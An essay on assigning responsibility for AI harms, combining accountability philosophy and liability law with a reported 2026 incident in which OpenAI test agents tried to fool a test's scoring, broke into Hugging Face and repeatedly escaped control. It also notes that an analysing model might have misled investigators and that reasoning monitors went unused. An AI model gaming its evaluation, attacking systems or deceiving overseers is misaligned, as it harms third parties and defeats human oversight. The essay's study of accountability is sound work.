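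OpenAI discovered its own part in the breach on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face announced the intrusion. On 17 July, it had contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*).

OpenAI looked beyond the on-call staff, where an inquiry seeking a culprit could have stopped, and concluded that it needed clearer rules about when to escalate a concern and who may stop a test. It now expects staff who receive one of the most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This is the kind of improvement to expect if Leveson's argument is right.

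The report is less helpful about decisions higher up. OpenAI already had software that monitors agents' written reasoning, but did not run it on these tests. The company claims that the current version would have alerted security staff more than a day before the breach, but that version was developed with hindsight, and nobody outside the company has confirmed the claim. Still, either somebody decided to leave the tests unmonitored or nobody considered monitoring them, and the managers responsible have more to explain than the on-call staff do.

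OpenAI limits its technical report to technical lessons and leaves its handling of such warnings to a separate review. The report says early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", while the summary published the same day says "should have", which comes closer to admitting fault. CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* describes the company's explanation as one of "systemic failure" in alignment (getting models to act as intended) and security. That explanation may well be accurate, but it doesn't establish whether any executive was negligent.

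### What outside investigators could find out

OpenAI also invited three researchers from METR and Redwood Research, two nonprofits that study AI risks. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that they spent six days at the company, took no payment and read about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning. They found that the agents in the breach were mainly trying to learn how the test's scoring worked so that they could fool it. This corrected the common belief that the agents were primarily looking for the answers.

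The terms of the visit excluded OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation and its planned remedies, which are the subjects that matter most for accountability. Wijk and colleagues answered seven agreed questions, mostly about a single week in July. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report except a general description of the terms, but the researchers could say whether it had removed anything important. They could not run the main model involved, and they relied heavily on another OpenAI model to analyse the records. Copies of that model had taken part in the attack, and the researchers could not rule out that it had misled them.

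METR wants future inquiries to go further. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR thinks a full investigation should examine whether training caused the behaviour and whether the developer's remedies would work, which could take weeks or months. A commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* on the forum LessWrong asked for "NTSB-level access and editorial independence". The comparison is apt because a company that invites investigators can also limit what they ask.

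Senator Josh Hawley asked OpenAI about decisions that the researchers had not examined. He sent the company 16 questions on 9 September, including why it had continued testing despite signs of trouble, and accused it of knowing about the agents' behaviour and letting the tests continue. MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident* (2026) points out that the independent researchers had not determined when OpenAI became aware. OpenAI's own report partly supports Hawley, because its on-call staff knew enough on 27 June to consider stopping a test. If the company's leaders did not know, it is less clear whether OpenAI as a company can be said to have known.

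Casar (2026), a member of the House of Representatives, had asked OpenAI for the agents' logs and called its reply "insufficient" because the company had not released them. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reports that, according to Hawley, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declined an invitation to the Senate hearing on 30 September. Hawley announced a bill to make companies liable for agents they design recklessly. METR's president, Chris Painter, asked for more public reporting of incidents. According to *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident* (Krishnan, 2026), the hearing ended without agreement on what to do next.

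The FTC can demand answers, but its inquiry is narrower because it covers unfair or deceptive practices that affect consumers (Keith, 2026, *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*). According to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*, the agency has subpoenaed both companies for marketing materials and documents about security incidents and safeguards, and reportedly plans to question their top executives. Such an inquiry could establish whether a company misled its customers about safety. It could easily miss a dangerous test that harmed only people or companies who weren't customers, such as Hugging Face, which was the target of an attack.

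California's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI and then sued it on 16 November. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports the state's allegation that OpenAI told investigators of more than 80 cases in which it lost control of agents during tests, but made only 27 public. Not all of these were successful attacks, and no court has tested the allegation. If it is true, voluntary disclosure left out about two-thirds of the cases.

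The lawsuit also raises doubts about OpenAI's new procedures. California alleges that on 20 September, after strengthening its security, OpenAI detected another escaped agent within minutes but let the training run continue for two more hours. OpenAI had announced its 30-minute rule less than a month earlier. If that alert was severe enough for the rule to apply, then before blaming anyone for the delay, investigators should ask whether the staff on duty had the authority and the means to stop the run.

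OpenAI's openness about the breach gave its critics material to use against it, and Hawley quoted the independent researchers' findings when he called the company reckless. Another developer might therefore decide not to invite researchers. A law modelled on the NTSB's could give investigators access without the company's consent and keep their conclusions out of suits for damages. It could also protect the on-call staff who explained why they let the test continue, while still letting regulators penalise the company for having no clear rule about when to stop a test.

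## Responsibility held by groups and by participants in a structure

A law that protected OpenAI's on-call staff but penalised the company would treat the company as at fault in its own right. This is hard to reconcile with Porter and colleagues' view that an institution's moral agency reduces to that of its members. Some philosophers think an organisation can be responsible even if all its members have good excuses. Others base responsibility on individuals' participation in an unjust process, or on their contribution to a bad outcome, whatever they intended.

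### A decision most members oppose

In *Group Agency* (2011), the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit argue that some organisations are agents, with judgements that can differ from those of their members. A puzzle about voting is central to their case. Suppose an AI company has a three-member release committee and a rule that it releases a model if and only if the training data are sound and the testing was adequate.

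| | Are the data sound? | Was the testing adequate? | Release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | Yes | No | No |
| **B** | No | Yes | No |
| **C** | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **Majority** | Yes | Yes | No |

Majorities find that the model meets each of the two conditions for release, but only C would release it. If the committee votes directly on release, it holds the model back but can't give a consistent reason, because it has also found that the model meets both conditions. If it votes on the data and the testing and then applies the rule, its decision fits its reasons, but the company releases the model against the judgement of two of the three committee members.

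This conflict is not especially rare. If each member answered both questions by tossing a coin, it would occur in 6 of the 64 possible combinations of answers, and in a very large committee the share would approach a quarter. Members who discuss the evidence may agree more often than chance would predict. But a company can also run into the conflict without noticing. For example, it might approve the data in March and the testing in June, and so commit itself to a release that most of the committee would oppose.

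The company's decision still depends entirely on the members' votes and the rule. The puzzle alone does not make the company responsible, since a simple voting machine would produce the same result. List and Pettit add three conditions, which they also apply to people. The agent must face a morally important choice, be able to understand and judge the options, and control which one it takes. A company that has its own test results and can hold a model back plausibly meets all three.

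Suppose the testing was inadequate and the model harms people. A was right about the testing. B was wrong about it but would have stopped the release because of the data. C was also wrong about the testing and wanted the release, but could not have made it happen alone. B and C can answer for their mistakes, and the executives who chose the voting procedure can answer for that choice, but the decision to release an inadequately tested model was the company's. List and Pettit want to hold the company responsible as well as its members. They worry that otherwise people could set up organisations whose harms no one could be held responsible for.

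The account also helps clarify what OpenAI knew before the Hugging Face breach. Even if no executive knew what the on-call staff knew in June, the company could be at fault if it could have set up a procedure for getting such warnings to someone with the power to stop the test.

### Whether punishing a firm punishes the innocent

A company can't go to prison, and when a regulator fines it, individuals bear the loss. Shareholders who have never heard of the release committee lose money, some employees may lose their jobs, and A may lose her bonus even though she was right about the testing. Critics therefore object that punishing a firm means punishing innocent people.

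Defenders of corporate responsibility can reply that harming someone is not the same as punishing them. A court that imprisons a father also hurts his children, but it does not condemn them. Similarly, a court that fines a company condemns the company's decision, although people who did not make that decision bear the cost. Shareholders have little reason to complain, because they bought a claim to the profits knowing that they might share in the losses. The reply is less convincing for employees, who may lose their livelihoods without ever having shared in the profits.

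A regulator can reduce this unfairness by changing how the company decides. For example, it could require the committee to hold back a model if any member considers its testing inadequate. That rule would have stopped the release in the example, and it would do the employees little harm. But a company that kept all its earnings from an early release would have a reason to try again, so regulators probably still need some fines.

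List and Pettit's account applies to each organisation separately. The vendor and the hospital are two agents, and no committee decided that the sepsis tool should operate alongside reduced nursing rounds. Holding each responsible for its own decision gives no one the task of examining how the decisions combine.

### Young's social connection model

Most writers on collective responsibility try to explain how a group can resemble a person who thinks and acts. Godoy (2013), in *Reconceiving Responsibility*, points out that the political philosopher Iris Marion Young avoids this difficulty by looking at processes that many people contribute to. Young (2005), in *Responsibility and Global Justice*, examines processes that produce structural injustice. She uses this term for cases where the combined actions of many people and institutions systematically threaten large groups with domination,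 or with losing the means to develop and use their abilities, while giving others power over them or abundant resources. Most of the people involved may simply be pursuing their own goals within accepted rules.

Her main example is the clothing industry. The American retailer J.C. Penney bought clothes through an American importer, which passed the specifications to an exporter in the Philippines. The exporter hired a contractor, who organised a chain of subcontractors, some of whom sent work out to people's homes. J.C. Penney had more than 2,000 suppliers in over 80 countries. Most workers in the factories at the bottom of such chains are women or girls, some only 13 or 14. They typically work 10 to 16 hours a day in peak season, and their wages often make up less than 6% of the retail price. Factory owners say they can't pay more because a competitor would undercut them.

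Young thinks managers who break labour laws deserve punishment, and she blames governments that fail to enforce those laws. She calls this the liability model, which assigns responsibility to particular agents who caused a harm voluntarily and with adequate knowledge of what they were doing. But activists rarely want to close a factory, because two more are likely to open elsewhere, and punishing its owner leaves retailers and shoppers free to carry on as before.

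She therefore adds a social connection model, in which everyone whose actions contribute to the unjust process shares a responsibility to change it. This responsibility is forward-looking, meaning a duty to bring about or prevent something in the future rather than fault for what has happened. A teacher has this kind of responsibility for her pupils without having done anything wrong.

Under this model, finding a factory manager guilty does not clear the company that placed the order. People also have to question conditions that a court would treat as normal, such as a brand spending more on advertising than on its workers' wages. Each participant is personally responsible for part of the outcome, though nobody can isolate that part. Since one shopper's boycott would not improve a distant factory, participants can fulfil their responsibility only by acting together. The workers share this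 responsibility. They have the strongest interest in better conditions and know the most about existing ones. Young cites research suggesting that monitoring schemes run by employers are often ineffective, or even harmful to workers, when they don't involve the workers meaningfully.

Participants differ in how much they should do, and Young's posthumous book, *Responsibility for Justice* (2011), proposes four considerations for judging this. A retailer with thousands of suppliers has more *power* over working conditions than a shopper does. A rich shopper has more *privilege* than a poor one and can change her habits with less hardship. Workers have the greatest *interest* in change. Members of a union or a student association have more *collective ability* because they are already organised.

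These considerations help people decide how much to do but not whether their plan is good. Godoy warns against taking responsibility for people without consulting them. In the 1990s a ban on child labour, supported by the International Labour Organization, left many children without an income overnight. Some went into sex work or moved to more dangerous workplaces.

### Whether people can neglect this duty without blame

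Young insists that people who share responsibility for a structure are not to blame for it. She thinks accusations make them defensive, so they look for someone else to accuse when they should be cooperating.

In her foreword to Young's book, the philosopher Martha Nussbaum objects that people can't stay free of blame forever. If a person has a duty to help change an unjust structure and a year later has done nothing, she is to blame for neglecting that duty. Otherwise her duty would always lie in the future, and she could go on neglecting it without her failure to act ever counting against her.

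Young's defenders can reply that most people take part in many more unjust processes than they could work to change. Someone who does nothing about clothing factories may be spending all her spare time on homelessness. The book leaves people to decide how much they can do, although others may criticise them for doing too little or for doing something useless.

This reply is fair for an ordinary shopper but much weaker for a retailer whose business is selling clothes. If the retailer has known about the factories for ten years and has never joined or proposed any effort to improve them, it can hardly claim to have been busy with other injustices. Nussbaum seems right about such cases, because without her correction the most powerful participants would have the greatest duty but face no blame for ignoring it.

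The review essay *Young on Responsibility and Structural Injustice* argues that Young gives up on liability too early because she assumes that a person is liable only if the harm would not have happened, or would have been less severe, without her. But if two people each light a fire big enough to burn down a house, and the fires merge, the law holds both of them liable. Holding one party liable also doesn't clear another. A factory owner can be liable for a dangerous workplace, and so can the brand that kept demanding faster delivery at lower prices.

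The essay also questions whether blame puts people off. Activists who blamed Nike for conditions in its suppliers' factories found it easier to mobilise consumers, partly because they could accuse a recognisable company. The essay objects that Young never explains what counts as "contributing" to an injustice, although her model depends on it. *Iris Young, Radical Responsibility, and War* argues that her model plays down the culpability of American voters who re-elected George W. Bush and thereby chose to continue the Iraq war.

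These objections are convincing for large buyers, who set prices and deadlines and can find out the effects. They are weaker for someone who buys one shirt, since it is hard to say what she should pay for or to whom. A duty to join with others makes more sense for her than a duty to pay compensation.

### Faultless responsibility

While Nussbaum wants to bring blame back into Young's account, the philosopher Luciano Floridi wants an account that can work without fault. *Faultless responsibility* (Floridi, 2016) considers harms that arise from actions that are each morally neutral. If Alice and Bob each intend to do different things, and their actions together cause a harm, neither may have meant to cause it. An ethics that judges only what people intend would overlook this harm. Floridi therefore starts from whoever or whatever the actions affect, and asks whether they are worse off.

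Floridi's procedure borrows from the training of neural networks, in which an error in the output leads to adjustments throughout the network. The first step is to identify the harmful outcome, and the second is to identify the people and organisations that together caused it. Each of them is by default fully responsible for the whole outcome, unless they can show that they were not involved. Society then changes the laws, incentives or customs that guide them, and repeats the procedure until the outcome is acceptable. Floridi took inspiration from strict liability, but he is writing about moral responsibility, and he wants to prevent harm more than to punish it. People who know in advance that they will all be responsible have a reason to restrain one another.

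Two Dutch court cases illustrate the idea. The traffic rules allowed at most two cyclists to ride side by side. In 1948 the Dutch Supreme Court ruled that if a third joins them, all three are entirely responsible, because any of them can easily correct the violation. But in 1931, when a fourth ship moored beside three others on a river where the limit was three, the court held only the fourth responsible, because the others would have found it much harder to move.

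Floridi accepts that it is sometimes unfair to hold people responsible for something they neither intended nor could have prevented, and he calls such cases tragic. In other cases, he thinks publicly announcing the rule at least partly makes up for the absence of intention, since cyclists who know the rule can take care not to let a third join them. He concedes in a footnote that a successful executive can risk challenging an immoral policy or resigning, while a young employee often can't.

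Advance notice makes responsibility fair only for people who can act on it. The cyclists could act on it, but the first three ships largely could not, so the court treated them differently. A cyclist who knows the rule and stays where he is when a third rider joins is also not really faultless. The two cases therefore support a view closer to the ordinary one, that people are responsible for what they could reasonably have corrected.

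Floridi's default would still matter in practice, because contributors would have to show why they should be excused. That is reasonable for a company, which can rely on its records, but much harsher on a nurse who would have to prove that she could not have noticed a patient.

He also acknowledges that full responsibility could make people too cautious. Careful cyclists might stop riding in pairs, leaving the road to careless ones. He suggests adjusting incentives so that people still take reasonable risks, as insurance does for firms.

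### Companies that deploy early because others do

The three accounts lead to different demands when companies put one another under pressure. In the earlier example of competition, five AI companies each save $30 million by skipping a safety test, and each skipped test adds $50 million to the expected cost of accidents. Suppose each company skips the test to deploy its model early, and does so because the others do.

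| | List and Pettit | Young | Floridi |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Company** | Answer for its own decision to skip the test | Work for a testing rule that binds all five, in proportion to its power | Answer for all the accidents, unless it can show that it was not involved |
| **Engineer** | Answer for her own advice and work | Organise with colleagues, including those at rival companies | Answer for all the accidents, unless she was not involved or could do nothing |
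| **Customer** | Answer for its own purchase, if it is an organisation | Join other customers in demanding test results | Answer for all the accidents, if its purchases helped to cause the rush |
| **Government** | Penalise companies at fault, and answer for its own failure to act | Set a common standard, and listen to the people at risk | Announce the rule in advance, and adjust incentives until the harm falls |

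On List and Pettit's account, a company may cite its rivals to explain its decision, but the decision is still its own. This account fits the example well because the five separate decisions produce all $250 million of the expected damage. It would fit less well if the models were dangerous only in combination, because each company could then say that its own model was safe. The industry as a whole is an agent only if it has some way to make decisions collectively. A trade association that had the power to set a testing standard and voted against one would be answerable for that decision.

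Young's model applies only if the rush to deploy is unjust as well as dangerous. By her definition, it is unjust only if it puts large groups of people under a systematic threat of domination or deprivation while others gain power or resources. The rush could meet this definition if the accidents mainly caused poor people to lose benefits or medical care, but not if they only caused the five companies to lose some customers.

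Where the model applies, competition reduces a company's blame but not its duty to help change the situation. A company that is the only one to run its test ends up $20 million worse off than if it had skipped the test, so it has some reason to want a rule that binds the others too. It can support legislation, offer to sign an agreement or publish what its own tests find. A company that lobbied against a common rule and then cited the lack of one as its excuse would make the situation worse.

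Power and privilege also affect a participant's responsibility. Young has some sympathy for subcontractors close to bankruptcy, but a leading AI company has far more money and more influence over lawmakers than they do. An engineer has little power alone, although she may know better than any regulator which test her company skipped. If many engineers at all five companies refuse to release untested models, their employers will find them hard to replace. Customers such as hospitals could also agree not to buy any model without seeing its test results.

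Floridi's default would make every company fully responsible for the whole $250 million. Whether this is fair depends on whether a company is more like a cyclist or a moored ship. A large company can usually afford to wait for a test. For a small one, $20 million may decide whether it survives, so it would have a better claim to an excuse. The government would also have to say in advance that companies that run their tests are not responsible for their rivals' accidents. Otherwise, careful companies might be the first to leave the market.

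The charge of unfairness is strongest when Floridi's default is applied to individual customers. Someone who pays for a chatbot to help with her homework gives the industry slightly more reason to hurry. Telling her that she is fully responsible for all the industry's accidents doesn't tell her what to do next. Young would ask her for something smaller and clearer, such as supporting a campaign for a testing rule.

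### When everyone's duty is no one's

*Shared Responsibility for the Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Buddeberg, 2026) applies Young's ideas to AI and combines them with those of the philosopher Karl-Otto Apel. Buddeberg welcomes the EU's AI laws but thinks that responsibility also means being able to justify one's actions to the people they affect, in addition to following rules and paying for damage. AI now affects almost everyone, often through the combined actions of many companies and users, so the people affected have to demand and examine these justifications together. They should also ask whether the existing rules are just, and whether society wants some kinds of AI at all.

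One of Buddeberg's examples, the work of data annotators, closely resembles Young's clothing factories. Annotators prepare the data from which AI models learn. *Feeding the Machine* (2024), by James Muldoon, Mark Graham and Callum Cant, describes annotators, particularly in East Africa and South-East Asia, who work extremely long hours on short contracts for pay at or below subsistence level. Shoppers may have some idea of how factories produce cheap clothes, but Buddeberg notes that very few users of AI know how much human work goes into it. Buddeberg also compares military AI to the nuclear arms race, because the possibility that one side will use such systems seems to force the others to acquire them.

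The most practical objection to this kind of shared responsibility is that, as Floridi himself warns, "everybody's problem becomes nobody's responsibility". If ten million people ought to press for a safety test, each can wait for the others, and nobody can point to the person who failed. Young learned from Hannah Arendt that guilt loses its meaning when everyone is guilty, and wanted a responsibility that people could share without guilt, but a duty that everyone shares can lose its meaning in the same way.

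Apel offers a partial answer. He holds that people are jointly responsible for discovering problems and for making sure that somebody is assigned to solve them. The ten million people do not have to test any models, but they do have to make sure that an institution has that job. Buddeberg cites the European AI Office, which the European Commission set up, as an example. People would then know whom to blame if the work did not get done, as with the overseers that Thompson proposed.

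However, someone must also assign the tasks, and everyone may leave that to others too. Buddeberg admits that many people will probably follow their personal interests. Large technology companies also have considerable control over the social media where much of the public debate takes place. Buddeberg replies that people have a duty to oppose injustice even when they are unlikely to succeed, but even if they do, that duty does not ensure that anyone runs the test.

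Proposing a joint arrangement usually takes much less sacrifice than carrying it out alone. Any of the five AI companies could suggest a joint testing body and lose only a small fraction of what it would lose by testing on its own, and all five would gain if the others agreed. A company that never makes such a proposal therefore has a poor excuse. If one company proposes the body and three others agree, the fifth can no longer claim to be skipping its test only because everyone else does.

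## Dividing liability for a jointly caused harm

Courts can divide the cost of a harm between parties who did not coordinate. In 1968 the tanker *Mary A. Whalen* ran aground near New York. The Coast Guard had failed to maintain a flashing light on a breakwater, and the captain had tried a risky turn without it. A trial judge put 75% of the fault on the ship and 25% on the Coast Guard, but an old rule for accidents at sea made each side pay half. In 1975 the US Supreme Court used this case to replace that rule with division according to fault.

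The accident would not have happened without both mistakes, but neither side could avoid liability by pointing to the other's. This is the best argument for holding particular people and firms accountable even if the risk arises from the whole system. A loss may depend on how many decisions interact, but somebody made each one, and a court can examine whether it was careless.

### Liability for one's own choices

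Hilbert (2026), in *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows*, applies this argument to machine learning and describes five layers of human choice in every AI system. Someone sets the training objective, a developer selects data and adjusts the model's behaviour, a deployer decides who will use the system and with what safeguards, a user gives it instructions, and someone must then watch for harm and correct it. At each layer, Hilbert would ask whether the choice was really that party's (attribution), whether it caused a foreseeable kind of harm (causation), and how much responsibility the party should bear (apportionment).

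Hilbert doesn't think developers are excused because they can't predict everything a model will do. He compares a developer to someone who makes a die, who chooses how many sides it has and how they are weighted, but not which number comes up. Similarly, the sepsis vendor chose what to train its tool for, even though it didn't choose which patients the tool would miss. It may have rewarded overall accuracy without giving extra weight to patients whose sepsis is also hard for nurses to recognise. The hospital's managers chose to cut the nursing rounds, and both the vendor and the hospital could have counted the missed cases afterwards.

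Hilbert grades responsibility by how specific a party's intention was and by what it knew or should have known. A vendor that knew about the tool's tendency and kept quiet would therefore bear more responsibility than one that carelessly failed to test for it.

California has adopted part of this reasoning. Since January 2026, a defendant in a civil case who developed, modified or used an AI system can't argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Mondaq's *California Eliminates The "Autonomous AI" Defense* explains that defendants can still dispute causation and foreseeability, or argue that someone else was at fault. The hospital could therefore still blame the vendor.

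Hilbert's emphasis on intention can mislead, because people also make deliberate choices at every layer of a well-designed system. The two doctors whose drugs interacted in an unknown way both chose their prescriptions, and neither was at fault. Tracing the choices therefore identifies whom to question, but fault depends on whether those people could have foreseen the harm and had a reasonable alternative. Courts have long applied these tests in negligence and product-defect cases. That supports Hilbert's view that AI requires no new legal categories, but it means his framework resolves fewer cases than its title suggests. Hilbert discloses that he has given expert testimony in litigation over social-media algorithms and AI.

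The framework also has no formula for each party's share of responsibility. Hilbert expects courts to set the shares by a rule, as they always have, but they have several rules to choose from.

### When the "but for" test fails

To decide whether a defendant caused a harm, courts usually ask whether the harm would have happened but for the defendant's conduct. This test works well when a harm needed two causes. On the simplest reading of the hospital's figures, the cut in rounds was a "but for" cause of 50 misses, and the tool's weakness was a "but for" cause of 30. Both totals include the 10 misses that needed both causes. This double counting is correct as long as the court is only identifying causes, because a harm can have more than one.

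The test fails when either of two causes would have been enough on its own. Suppose that either the cut or the tool's weakness alone would have left five of the 70 patients unnoticed. The hospital can truthfully say that full rounds would not have saved them, and the vendor can say the same about a better tool. The test then implies that neither caused these five misses, although all five patients would have been noticed if both firms had done better. The yearly totals don't show whether there are any such patients, because the totals would be the same if the cut alone explained 35 misses, the weakness alone explained 15, either one was enough for 5, and the other 15 required both.

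Many American courts ask whether each defendant's conduct was a "substantial factor" in the harm, which leaves juries to decide what "substantial" means. Porter and colleagues' test, which lawyers call NESS, is more precise. Under it, something is a cause if it was a necessary part of a set of conditions sufficient for the harm. For the five patients, the cut in rounds was enough to cause the harm even with an ordinary tool, and the tool's weakness was enough even with full rounds, so both count as causes. Because many trivial or innocent contributions would count too, courts also require that the harm be of the kind whose risk made the conduct careless.

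Sometimes a claimant knows that one of several people caused the harm but can't prove which. In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters carelessly fired towards a third, and a pellet from one of their guns hit him in the eye. California's supreme court required each shooter to prove that the pellet wasn't his, and held both liable because neither could.

Patients' families face a related difficulty if they sue one at a time. A family usually has to show that the defendant more likely than not caused the harm. Suppose that the hospital and the vendor were both careless, that the only evidence is the yearly figures, and that neither full rounds nor a better tool would have led nurses to miss anyone new. With full rounds, nurses would have noticed 50 of the 80 missed patients, so the chance that the cut made the difference for a particular patient is 62.5%. The chance that the tool's weakness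 made the difference is 30 out of 80, or 37.5%. If all 80 families sued, the hospital would lose every case and the vendor would win them all, even though a better tool would have prevented 30 misses.

Some courts award damages in proportion to the probability that the harm would not have happened without the doctor's mistake. Under that approach, the hospital would pay for the equivalent of 50 patients and the vendor for 30. Together they would pay for 80, which is 10 more than the 70 misses their conduct added.

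### The Shapley division

The mathematician Lloyd Shapley published a method in 1953 that avoids this double counting. It adds the parties one at a time, records how much harm each adds, and averages each party's amounts over all possible orders. If the hospital's cut comes first, it adds 40 misses and the tool's weakness then adds 30. If the weakness comes first, it adds 20 and the cut then adds 50. The hospital's share is therefore 45 misses, the average of 40 and 50, and the vendor's is 25, the average of 30 and 20.

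For two parties *i* and *j*, where *v* is the number of extra misses that a condition or a combination of conditions produces, the share of *i* is

½ [*v*(*i*) + *v*(*i* and *j*) − *v*(*j*)].

The shares always add up to the total, parties with identical effects get equal shares, and a party with no effect gets nothing. With two parties, the method splits the interaction equally, so each gets 5 of the 10 misses that needed both. The equal split is a reasonable convention, but the hospital's records don't show that five of those patients are attributable to the vendor rather than the other party.

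The result also depends on who counts as a party. Suppose the hospital's board and its managers both had to approve the cut, and a court treats them as separate parties. The board, the managers and the vendor are then each assigned 23⅓ misses. Without any change in what anyone did, the hospital's total rises from 45 to 46⅔ and the vendor's share falls.

The starting point matters more, because the 70 extra misses are counted from the vendor's forecast of 10. If the vendor had clearly disclosed that its tool tends to miss hard cases, and the hospital had knowingly accepted 30 misses on full rounds, the remaining 50 would all come from the cut. The vendor's share would fall from 25 to 0, even though the tool and the patients were the same. Somebody therefore has to decide what each party was entitled to expect of the other before anyone can calculate shares.

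Courts also consider fault and public policy, which a formula based only on the number of misses would leave out. The vendor's causal share is about 36% (25 of 70), but a jury might assign the vendor more if it hid the weakness, or nothing if it could not have discovered the weakness. As a matter of policy, employers generally pay for harm that their staff carelessly cause at work, partly because employers can insure against it and improve how people work. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) suggests basing regulatory duties on a similar mixture of each actor's contribution, knowledge, control and ability to prevent harm.

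### Who pays if the vendor is insolvent

Suppose a woman dies because she went unnoticed, which would not have happened without both the hospital's cut in rounds and the weakness in the vendor's tool. A jury sets damages at $1 million and assigns 60% of the fault to the hospital and 40% to the vendor. If the vendor is insolvent, the amount her family receives depends on the liability rule.

Under *several liability*, each defendant pays only its own share. Under *joint and several liability*, the family can collect the whole sum from either defendant, which can then claim reimbursement for the other's share. *Strict liability* means the family doesn't have to prove carelessness, though the court may still have to divide the damages. *Channelling* makes one party liable for everything, whoever was at fault.

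*Market-share liability* applies when nobody can identify the supplier. In 1980 California's supreme court allowed it for women who developed cancer after their mothers took the drug DES during pregnancy. Many companies had sold the same drug, and decades later the women could not prove whose product their mothers had taken. Each company had to pay according to its share of the market unless it could prove it had not made the dose. The rule might suit several vendors that sold copies of one model, if nobody could tell whose copy a hospital used. It is less suitable for vendors of different models, because a popular model may be safer than an obscure one.

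| Rule | Both firms can pay | The vendor can pay nothing |
|---|---|---|
| **Several** | Hospital pays $600,000, vendor $400,000 | Family loses $400,000 |
| **Joint and several** | The same in the end, but the family can collect it all from either | Hospital pays $1 million |
| **Market-share** | Each possible supplier pays according to its market share | Family usually loses the insolvent supplier's share |
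| **Strict, if only the vendor is liable** | Vendor pays $1 million | Family gets nothing |
| **Channelling to the vendor** | Vendor pays $1 million | Family gets nothing unless insurance covers it |
| **Channelling to the hospital** | Hospital pays $1 million | No change for the family |

Defenders of joint and several liability say that when one wrongdoer is insolvent, another firm at fault should bear the loss, not the victim. The rule also gives the hospital a reason to check that the vendor has insurance before buying the tool. But a firm that was only 5% at fault might have to pay all the damages if it is the only one with money. Many American states have therefore abolished the rule or limited it, for instance to defendants with a large share of the fault.

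Dividing liability became a practical question when Character Technologies, which runs the chatbot app Character.ai, filed for bankruptcy in October 2026. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Disney strikes $20-million deal for Character.ai’s assets* (2026), Megan Garcia had sued the company and Google after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. Hilbert notes that Google, which did not deploy the chatbot, remained a defendant because it had allegedly contributed the underlying technology while knowing the risks.

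CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* reports that both companies agreed in early 2026 to settle several families' lawsuits. Other claims remain, and Mint's *AI startup with 12 million users faces bankruptcy* says that Character.ai hopes to resolve them all through the bankruptcy. In its court papers, Character.ai listed assets and debts of between $50 million and $100 million each, and it was losing $8 million to $9 million a month. Claimants may have to share what remains with other creditors. Joint and several liability would help them if they could prove that a solvent company was liable for the same harm, but the bankruptcy does not make that easier to prove.

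In *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous*, Porcaro (2026) proposes combining strict liability with joint and several liability. American courts apply strict liability to activities such as blasting with dynamite, which remain dangerous even when everyone takes reasonable care. Porcaro argues that advanced AI endangers computer systems in a similar way, and suggests that a company hosting a model and the model's user could both be liable for the whole of any harm. Courts would then not have to decide what counts as reasonable care in a field that changes every few months. The comparison with blasting fits the agents that broke into Hugging Face better than it fits a sepsis tool, which a hospital can make much safer by keeping its nursing rounds.

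Many countries channel liability for nuclear accidents to the operator of the power station, even if a supplier's faulty part caused the accident, and require the operator to carry insurance. Victims know whom to sue, and suppliers don't all have to insure against the same disaster. Chen (2026), in *Operational Responsibility in AI Governance*, would put primary accountability for AI on decisions about deployment, but would not go as far as nuclear law, since developers would keep some obligations.

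Reed and colleagues object to putting all regulatory obligations on one party, because that party would have to answer for things it could neither know nor control. The objection also applies to channelling liability. A hospital can't retrain a vendor's model, and making the hospital pay for every miss would weaken the vendor's reason to correct the model, much as a cap on damages does. The vendor could promise to reimburse the hospital, but the promise is worthless if the vendor is insolvent.

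### Benavides v. Tesla

A Florida jury has divided fault between a driver and the company that made his car's driver-assistance system. In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through a junction at about 62 miles per hour and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and seriously injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. Both were standing beside the SUV.

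Hanson Bridgett's *Tesla's "Nuclear" Verdict* (2025) reports the plaintiffs' argument that Tesla had exaggerated what its Autopilot system could do, which made drivers inattentive, and that the system was defective because it did not recognise the SUV and brake. In August 2025 the jury found that a defect in the car and McGee's negligence were both legal causes of the harm. It assigned 67% of the responsibility to McGee and 33% to Tesla.

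These percentages show how a legal division can differ from a causal one. If the crash would not have happened without both McGee's inattention and the defect, Shapley's method would give each party half. The jury presumably gave McGee more because it thought his conduct was worse. It did not have to explain its figures, and another jury might have chosen different ones. If Tesla's claims about Autopilot encouraged McGee to look away, as the plaintiffs argued, Tesla also helped cause the inattention for which the jury assigned him 67%.

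The jury set compensation at $129 million. Florida has largely replaced joint and several liability with several liability, so Tesla owes only its 33% of that, which Insurance Journal (2026) reports as $19.5 million for Benavides's estate and $23.1 million for Angulo. McGee's 67% comes to about $86 million. Insurance Journal reports that he had already settled, and the plaintiffs can't collect any shortfall from Tesla.

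The jury also awarded $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla, which required clear and convincing evidence of intentional misconduct or gross negligence. Tesla therefore owes about $243 million, most of it in punitive damages, even though the jury put most of the responsibility on McGee. Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) argues that the verdict should warn the company that blaming the driver may not persuade juries.

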